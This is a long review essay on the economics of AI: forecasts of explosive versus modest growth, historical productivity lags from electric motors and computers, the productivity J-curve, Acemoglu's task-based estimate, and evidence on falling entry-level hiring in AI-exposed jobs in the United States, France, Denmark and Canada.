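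Restrepo concludes that AI does not cause a growth explosion, because he assumes compute grows at a steady rate. If the economy instead spent a constant share of output on compute, and the price of compute stayed the same, output growth of 40% would raise compute growth to 40%. Output growth would then rise to 53%, and after another round to 71%. His steady 40% growth therefore applies to an economy where something other than money, such as the time it takes to build chip factories, limits the supply of compute.

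The objection to the explosive case is that the tasks people do could be weak links that hold back growth. The table assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between people's tasks and machines' tasks. If the elasticity is lower, growth takes off much later.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that calculates how fast compute grows instead of assuming a rate. Investment in chips, data centres and better software increases "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. More effective compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more for running the trained systems adds digital workers to each of those tasks. The extra output pays for further investment.

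Users of the simulation choose its most important assumptions, including how much effective compute it takes to automate all work. If that is 10,000 times what the economy has now, full automation takes four years when effective compute grows tenfold every year, and about 13 years when it doubles every year. Growth is also slower if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, if chip factories and data centres are costly to expand quickly, or if energy or land runs short.

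Some of *GATE*'s simplifications probably make growth too fast. It leaves out new tasks for people and does not distinguish mental work from physical work. In its basic version, a planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest, while real investors may hold back because they are unsure what AI will be able to do. But it also omits technological progress outside AI, which would add to growth.

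### Past accelerations and Nordhaus's tests

Trammell and Korinek show that growth in world output per person has sped up over the past five centuries, as one country after another industrialised. Benjamin Jones puts growth after the industrial revolution at about 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700. Growth rates can therefore change by a factor of ten, and steady growth in the United States is a poor reason to rule out such a change.

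This history is much weaker evidence of how quickly growth could accelerate. The industrial rise in growth took generations, whereas a rise from 2% to 20% within a decade or two would be just as large and far faster. Trammell and Korinek do not treat the historical curve as a forecast, but they cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimate about a 50% chance that growth would increase at least tenfold if AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks arrives this century. Erdil and Besiroglu based that estimate on their judgement of many arguments, not just the historical data.

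The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth had already begun to accelerate. If machines were becoming good substitutes for workers, growth would be speeding up and capital's share of income would be rising. If customers were switching to goods that computers produce, those goods would make up a growing share of world spending. According to Trammell and Korinek, he concluded that the evidence up to 2020 on balance supported neither possibility.

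One of these signs, an unusually high capital share of income, was present in the United States by late 2026. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that labour's share of national income is at a historic low. But that share was already falling before the current wave of AI, and growth has not clearly departed from its earlier trend. Truthdig also cites estimates that AI investment accounts for about half of recent growth. Building data centres adds to output even if the AI they run never raises productivity, so this growth is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

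### What economists and other forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they forecast American growth, first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The survey took participants eight hours on average.

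In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. This is close to human-level AI at human cost. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth over the five years before each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
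|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues put only a 10% chance on growth above 7% by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress. However, fewer than 150 of the 4,866 experts they invited completed the survey. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and location, which made little difference, but they could not adjust for other factors that made people willing to spend eight hours taking part.

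The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the economists' reasons for their low forecasts. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power stations and data centres take years to build. The economists also expected an ageing population, trade wars and political instability to hold growth back. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these problems.

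### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the AI company Anthropic, worked out how three rates of AI progress would affect the American economy by 2030. They say the scenarios are not predictions, and they attach no probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
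| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In Korinek and colleagues' model, GDP grows by 2% a year without AI and by as much as 15% a year in the extreme scenario. Growth that fast requires AI's share of work to rise about twentyfold from its mid-2026 level, which they put at roughly 1.4%. Such growth could not last long in the model, because AI affects only cognitive jobs, which make up 62% of employment, and the boost fades once AI has spread through them.

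In Korinek and colleagues' model, automated research adds surprisingly little, leaving the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, even in the extreme scenario. The effect is small because the research budget grows only in line with GDP, ideas get harder to find, and the benefits take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues call this result a likely lower bound, partly because better research in their model does not lead to better AI. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model assumes the resulting speed of progress, so it cannot show whether such progress is possible.

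Truthdig notes that Anthropic published the scenarios two months before it sold shares to the public, and AI companies benefit when investors believe in very fast growth. The economist Servaas Storm told Truthdig that the extreme scenario is impossible. He calculates that productivity would have to rise 42% in five years, or about 7% a year, which has never happened. The lack of precedent is a reason for doubt, but people living before the industrial revolution could have doubted the growth that followed for the same reason.

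He also raises a stronger objection, asking who would buy the extra output if more than one in nine workers were unemployed. In the extreme scenario, GDP is about $11 trillion higher than without AI, while total pay is almost unchanged, so nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital. If they did not spend or invest it, sales would fall short and growth would slow. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such a shortfall.

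The scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so current data are not yet enough to distinguish them. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

People who expect slow growth may still expect very capable AI. In the survey, the median economist forecast growth of 3.3% under the rapid scenario, which includes robots that can do most physical work. Anthropic's model gives 15% under its extreme scenario, which leaves those robots out. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

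The speed of adoption accounts for part of the gap. In the extreme scenario, firms use AI for 60% of the work it can help with, up from about 10% in mid-2026. By Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula, this raises total factor productivity by about 14%. If firms used equally capable AI for only 20% of that work, the gain would be about 5%.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030, but a much weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had nearly 20 years to adopt the technology. Economists who still expect growth of 3.5% then have to believe that something else will remain scarce, such as energy, minerals or work that only people can do. A shrinking workforce is not enough to justify that forecast, because machines in the rapid scenario could do most of the missing work. If AI becomes as capable as that scenario assumes, 3.5% looks too low.

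A weakness of the models with very high growth is that they assume nothing important stays scarce. Hanson's 45% growth requires machines that can fully replace workers. Restrepo's 40% also requires AI that can do every kind of research, and compute that grows by 30% a year indefinitely. No one has observed any of these conditions across a whole economy.

Economists' modeling habits may also have kept some forecasts low. Trammell and Korinek argue that most growth theorists consider only models in which long-run growth is roughly constant, because that matches the past century or two. Aghion and colleagues, for example, focused on the case where people and machines are poor substitutes in research, partly because good substitutes would make growth explode. That choice is reasonable for explaining the past, but it excludes the explosive growth that human-level AI might cause.

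## Why productivity lags behind new technology

Economists who expect modest growth even from very capable AI often point to earlier inventions that took decades to raise output per hour, usually electric motors and computers. Both worked well long before most firms had reorganized their work to benefit much from them.

### Electric motors and the factory floor

Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. Yet for about three decades before the First World War, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

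Factories built for steam or water power used it to turn heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. When electricity arrived, many owners kept this layout and added motors that each turned one section of shafting for a group of machines, an arrangement called group drive. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through quickly without doubling back. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

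Factory owners were slow to switch to electric power because their old factories still worked and replacing them was not profitable. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power stations brought the price down. In the 1920s, when investment was high, firms built new plants designed for unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

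Electricity was probably not the only cause of faster productivity growth in American factories. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly pay, adjusted for prices, was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Britain also electrified its factories but had a different labour market. Its manufacturing productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, a much smaller acceleration than the American one. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American firms' long experience with high wages, and part to a supply of high-school graduates who could learn new routines quickly.

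### Computers and the Solow paradox

American productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, as computers were spreading. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) starts from this remark.

In the best-known answer, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the dynamos that generated electric power and suggested that both needed a long transition. The timing fitted quite well. Computers and other office machines supplied at most 1.5% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, and about 18% by 1992. David and Wright estimated that computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electrification had through American factories by the start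 of the twentieth century.

Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* recounts that output per hour then grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and the first years of the 2000s, before the boom ended. The lag was therefore shorter for computers than for electricity, and the period of faster growth was shorter too.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use three earlier inventions to explain why some technologies raise productivity growth for longer than others. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces installed it, but its direct contribution to growth stopped once they all had it. The dynamo kept contributing because it kept improving and led to other inventions, such as new factory layouts. The microscope made research more efficient. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text,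 code and images, resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but that firms will probably take a long time to absorb it.

David and Wright warned in 1999 against reading too much into the comparison. It showed that disappointment with computers was premature, but not that a productivity surge had to follow. The evidence on lags also has a selection problem, because economists study the lags of technologies that eventually succeeded, and inventions that never raise productivity look the same in their first twenty years.

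### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. They record a firm's purchase of a computer as an investment. When its staff spend months redesigning procedures and training one another to use the computer, statisticians count the hours as an input but usually record no output. Measured productivity falls even though the firm has made something valuable. Later the new procedures raise output, but the accounts don't list them as an asset, so measured productivity grows too fast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this dip and later overshoot the productivity J-curve.

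Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who each settle ten claims a day. It adopts AI, and for two years ten of the staff only reorganise the work. Then they go back to settling claims, and the firm settles 1,150 a day. The table excludes the price of the AI.

| Period | Claims settled a day | Productivity as measured | Productivity corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Two years of reorganising | 900 | 9 | 10 |
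| Afterwards | 1,150 | 11.5 | 11 |

The corrected figure for the two middle years counts the reorganisation as output, valued at the 100 claims a day the firm gave up to do it. Over two years, this investment adds up to a fifth of a year's output. If the firm needs to earn 25% a year on it to cover interest and wear, 50 of the extra claims it later settles each day are the return on the investment. The other 100 are a true gain of 10%. The official figures would show a 10% fall and then a 28% jump.

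The correction removes the dip but not the wait, since the insurer still gains nothing for two years.

For the whole economy, the amount by which official figures understate yearly productivity growth is roughly

m × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here s is recorded investment in the new technology as a share of output, and m is the hidden spending per recorded dollar. If s is 1%, m is 3 and investment grows 20 percentage points faster than the stock, the figures understate growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same pace, even if firms go on reorganising.

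Hidden assets are difficult to measure, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate them from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, and the gap widens with the firm's spending on software, the researchers treat the gap as hidden assets plus the cost of installing new equipment. On this basis, they estimate that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software explained more of this difference than computer hardware did.

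"The Productivity J-Curve" judged that AI's effect on measured productivity was still small in 2017. For AI to account for that year's share of the slowdown in American growth, firms would have needed about $107 billion of hidden investment, or 2.7 to 4.1 times their recorded spending on AI. That was plausible, because earlier research had found that investors valued a dollar of computers at up to $11.80. But the method infers hidden investment from share prices, which also rise when a firm gains market power or when investors are too optimistic. If investors overvalue AI companies today, the method would count the excess as hidden assets. The J-curve is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why productivity lags than as a measure of hidden investment.

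### Experiments and national figures

Baily and colleagues list several experiments that found quick gains from AI on single tasks. Call-centre workers who used an AI assistant became 14% more productive, programmers with a coding assistant finished a task almost 56% faster, and writers using ChatGPT worked faster and produced better text. The tools in these trials were much weaker than those of late 2026.

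Such gains are smaller when measured across the whole economy. If customer support made up 2% of all work, a 14% gain there would cause a one-time rise of about 0.3% in output per hour across the economy. Spread over five years, that rise would be too small to detect in the national accounts. Gains on one task are also smaller when measured across a whole job. If a programmer spends half the week writing code and AI cuts that time by 56%, the saving is 28% of the week, and some of it goes to checking what the AI wrote. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which Baily and colleagues cite, more than 80% of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

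US productivity growth is good but not extraordinary. Output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so generative AI cannot explain the first three years of the improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes, though they expect large and lasting effects later.

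In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". He put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* says the growth could instead come from building data centres, and notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. The economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that productivity gains from AI were not yet visible in national data, but in March 2026 he added that revised figures were showing signs of them.

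One measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, however, removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By that measure, Delo reports, productivity in the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2% higher than a year earlier. Brynjolfsson said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend, and growth since then has been 2.1%, slower than the rate that prompted his claim.

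Figures for single quarters are even less informative. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.6% at an annual rate, and the bureau revised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. That 0.7-point revision was about ten times the yearly effect of AI in the best-known cautious forecast.

### Acemoglu's forecast

That forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It uses a result known as Hulten's theorem, which says that a small improvement in some tasks raises total productivity by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula, and the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two side by side:

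| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Rise in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Each result is the product of the four numbers above it. Each input differs by at most a factor of three between estimates, but the results differ by a factor of ten. Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy that AI affects, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel.

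Acemoglu's second input includes a lag. In a 2026 essay, summarised by the business magazine Inc. Russia, he wrote that by the end of the decade AI should be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks making up about 20% of American work. Judging by how electricity and computers spread, he expected firms to automate only about a quarter of that work within ten years. Because the forecast assumes slow adoption, it is not independent evidence that AI will spread slowly.

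In June he still expected a gain of roughly 0.55% over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026). Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'* quotes him calling the 5% figure "no more than a guesstimate". He concedes that models have improved faster than he expected, but argues that few applications are easy to adopt. His example is speech recognition, which he has used since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. The software was advertised as 99% accurate, but he still had to reread every email because the remaining 1% could change its meaning.

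Developments since 2024 suggest that both of Acemoglu's factors were too low. On the share of tasks, the blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares his inputs with an estimate that Anthropic made in January 2026. Workers were by then using its model, Claude, for tasks that account for about 18% to 20% of all pay, roughly the share that Acemoglu thought AI might be able to do by the end of the decade. Anthropic estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points in annual productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for failures and new bottlenecks.

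That estimate has the opposite weakness. Anthropic does not assess whether the AI is worth using, on the grounds that people who use it have already decided that it is. But when some workers use Claude for a task, many others may not, and Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI's share of people's work was still only about 1.4% in mid-2026. Acemoglu's 4.6% over ten years would imply about 0.9% after two years if adoption rose in a straight line. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, so a share already above 0.9% suggests that the final share will be well above 4.6%.

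The 27% cost saving came from experiments with early tools and is close to the saving in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario. Suppose AI reaches 15% of the economy, about three times Acemoglu's share, and saves 36%, as in their middle scenario. With Acemoglu's figure for labour's share, productivity rises by 2.9% over ten years. That is more than four times his forecast but only about 0.3 points a year, which could easily go unnoticed in the national figures.

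The formula works for small changes, so it isn't suited to human-level AI. It leaves out new products and faster research, and it assumes that each task's share of the economy stays about the same when AI makes the task cheaper.

### Whether human-level AI would shorten the lag

Acemoglu expects AI to spread perhaps even more slowly than electricity, because firms have to divide tasks between models and people, retrain specialists and work out what they can rely on models to do. These obstacles exist for the AI of 2026 because it does only part of the work. Human-level AI that cost the same as a human worker could redesign the procedures, write the software and then do the job, so nobody would need retraining. At the insurer, such AI could have done the reorganising, perhaps in weeks, while the ten staff who spent two years on it kept settling claims.

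Lessons would spread faster too. Britain built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this rapid catch-up to British firms not having to repeat the pioneers' mistakes. With human-level AI, one firm's experience could reach others as a software update. There are early signs of this kind of change. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that a small group of "power users" already automate whole streams of work with AI agents, although many businesses still use AI very little.

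The argument that the lag would persist even with human-level AI is strongest where past delays had little to do with know-how. Many factory owners in 1910 could have learned about unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, but their existing buildings still worked. If firms replace buildings only when they wear out after 30 years, half of them will still be standing after 15, however quickly an AI can design better ones. Rivals can speed this up by building new plants and undercutting the old ones, but construction takes time. Cheap electricity also required new power stations and changes in regulation that let utilities serve whole regions. An AI system could draft such changes quickly, but it could not enact them.

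Labour was also expensive in the 1920s, which pushed firms to reorganise. If human-level AI held wages down, established firms would be under less pressure to reorganise, at least until competitors that used AI began to take their customers.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI to affect output with "long and variable lags". They accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, but because of these lags they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which would be about double the recent American rate. That forecast implies a shorter lag than electricity's, since growth took nearly 40 years to speed up after the first power stations.

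The lag would probably shrink most in work done entirely on computers, where a new firm needs little equipment and has no old procedures, and least in hospitals, construction and manufacturing. Established firms in late 2026 are a poor test of this because they are fitting unreliable AI into work designed for people, much as factory owners once attached electric motors to drive shafts built for steam engines. Firms that AI agents set up and run from the start would be a better test.

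## What labour markets show so far, 2022 to 2026

By late 2026, AI had not changed national employment much, as expected of a technology that had barely changed national productivity. The likely exception is young people looking for their first office jobs. Employers in several countries have hired fewer of them since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

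### How researchers measure exposure

Most studies give each occupation an exposure score, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up, and compare jobs with high and low scores. One widely used score comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task counts in full if a language model could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, and counts half if the model would need extra software. For example, a bookkeeping job with ten equally important tasks would score 0.6 if a language model could halve the time for four of them on its own and another four with extra software.

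Other scores record how people already use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared several scores in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. Three scores based on predictions have correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 with one another, but the Anthropic score has correlations of only 0.55 to 0.65 with the rest. The jobs a study lists as exposed therefore depend on the score it uses.

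Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, defends exposure scores on the grounds that Eloundou and colleagues' ratings closely match how people later used Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and that the scores predict changes in employment. The match with Copilot use is good evidence that the ratings identify jobs in which people use AI. The link with employment is weaker support, because a researcher who uses it to validate the scores cannot also use it to show that AI caused the changes.

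A high score does not predict job losses, because employment can grow in jobs that technology makes more productive, as it did for programmers and airline pilots. Pay can also rise or fall. 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) describes David Autor and Neil Thompson's comparison of two jobs that computers changed over 40 years. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%, and employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. Computers took over the routine parts of accounting clerks' work and left the parts that need expertise, so fewer people did the job for higher pay. They took over the expert part of inventory clerks' work, so many more people could do it.

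### Fewer beginners on American payrolls

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest, with 89 for every 100 in 2022 instead of 110. About half of that shortfall, which was 15% in July 2025, is an actual decline, and the other half is missed growth.

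Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of jobs. Firms hired fewer young workers but did not push existing ones out, since departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's data to separate jobs in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more. Where working with Claude was more common, employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster. The researchers suspect that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from practice, which beginners lack. Their evidence for the textbook half of this idea is weak, because the pattern is no longer statistically significant once they control for the share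 of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the national decline is smaller. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell 13% relative to the least exposed in ADP's data, but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20%. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Some young people may have taken office jobs in hospitals and local government instead of in the firms that ADP serves. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, though it may be about right for white-collar business.

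This also explains why national studies find so little. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had barely changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab's 2026 work again found little relationship between exposure and total employment, as did a follow-up that allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed jobs. In ADP's data, the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for 57% of young people's jobs, so an 11% fall there cut that age group's employment by about 6%. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the workforce in the data, so the loss is at most 0.6% of all jobs, and growth in other jobs made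 up for most of it. The Budget Lab uses the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month and would struggle to detect a change that small.

Studies of new graduates disagree in a similar way. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates with the most exposed degrees were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13% less, partly because they went into lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with either older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job adds nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but still shows no significant rise that summer.

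Both results can be right. If a fifth of graduates have the most exposed degrees and an extra 5% of them go without work, unemployment among all graduates rises by one point at most, which is hard to detect in a survey. Graduates who take worse jobs do not count as unemployed. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that unemployment among new graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, but that rise could have many causes.

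Layoffs account for a smaller part of AI's effect on jobs so far. Employers cited AI in 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, or 22% of all announced cuts, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*. That is about 0.07% of the American workforce, and an employer who cites AI may have other reasons to cut. But people who lose exposed jobs seem to have more trouble finding new ones. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 laid-off workers and classed 30% of them as probably displaced by AI, based on their occupation, their industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the position. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* reports that workers in this group who lost their jobs from 2025 on searched about a month longer than other laid-off workers. Before 2023, the same kind of worker had no such disadvantage. The delay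 was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people, so the experience that protects older workers in their jobs does not help them much after a layoff.

### Firms that use AI, in Denmark and France

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't isolates AI's effect better than comparing occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this for Denmark by surveying workers about whether their employers encouraged them to use AI and matching the answers to official records on the firms. According to Chandar, they found small effects overall up to 2024 and no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had adopted AI and those that had not.

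An American study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found the opposite, that firms that adopted AI had fewer junior workers. The study identified these firms from their job advertisements, and they already differed somewhat from other firms before adopting AI. Firms that advertise for AI specialists are a narrower group than firms that encourage staff to use a chatbot, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chandar also mentions differences in the two countries' institutions and in the statistical methods. The Danish data end in 2024, when the national American survey also showed almost no effect.

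The Banque de France's study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, combines both approaches. It appeared in October 2026 and covers January 2019 to March 2026. Bergeaud and colleagues used a language model to rate the skills needed in more than 1,500 French occupations, allowing for work that depends on human contact or professional expertise. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap was 20.8 percentage points for this age group and 3.8 for people over 50. Temporary contracts did not make up for the drop, since young people's hires on all contracts fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in the least exposed. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI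 en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires over a year.

Job losses were smaller than the drop in hiring because fewer people left as well. Endings of young people's permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. A highly exposed occupation that used to have 100 such hires and 100 endings a year would now have about 72 hires and 77 endings. It would lose about five young workers a year, compared with 28 if endings had not fallen. Dismissing permanent staff is difficult in France, so employers can shrink more easily by leaving posts unfilled.

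The firm-level part of the French study covers about 6,000 firms, of which nearly 600 reported intensive use of AI in early 2026. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that hiring of young people has fared worse at the intensive users than at other firms since late 2022, with no significant difference in total employment. But the survey asked about AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened. Firms already cutting back on juniors may have turned to AI afterwards, so the researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap.

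French firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, according to a survey of some 7,000 firms by Genre and Parpais for the Banque de France. In early 2026, two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions.

Evidence for an AI effect is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence in November 2026 that AI had substantially reduced hiring (reported in Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects young people generally.

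### Rival explanations

Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, any of which could explain the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences by adding information about each occupation to their comparison. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026.

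| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 |
| How often job advertisements offer remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work advertised and degrees together | 8.0 |

Economists at Google favoured interest rates as the explanation, according to Fortune (2026). American rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. However, the test measures sensitivity using earlier rate changes, which mostly affected industries that make goods,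 so it may miss harm that the 2022 increases did to software firms that relied on cheap funding.

The end of the technology hiring surge explains some of the decline but not its later part. Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to other jobs early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and the other 17 have since taken it below that level. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. Programmers have nevertheless done especially badly. French firms hired 42% fewer developers and computer engineers in their twenties on permanent contracts in 2026 than in 2022.

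Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. Managers may hesitate to hire beginners they cannot train in person. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could account for the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs. The payroll data do not support this, since the gap shrinks only from 17.9 to 15.2 points after accounting for remote work and also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home. However, Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and graduates' unemployment in 2026. Remote work and AI may also act together. The French researchers suggest that remote work made firms write down their procedures, which made the work easier to automate.

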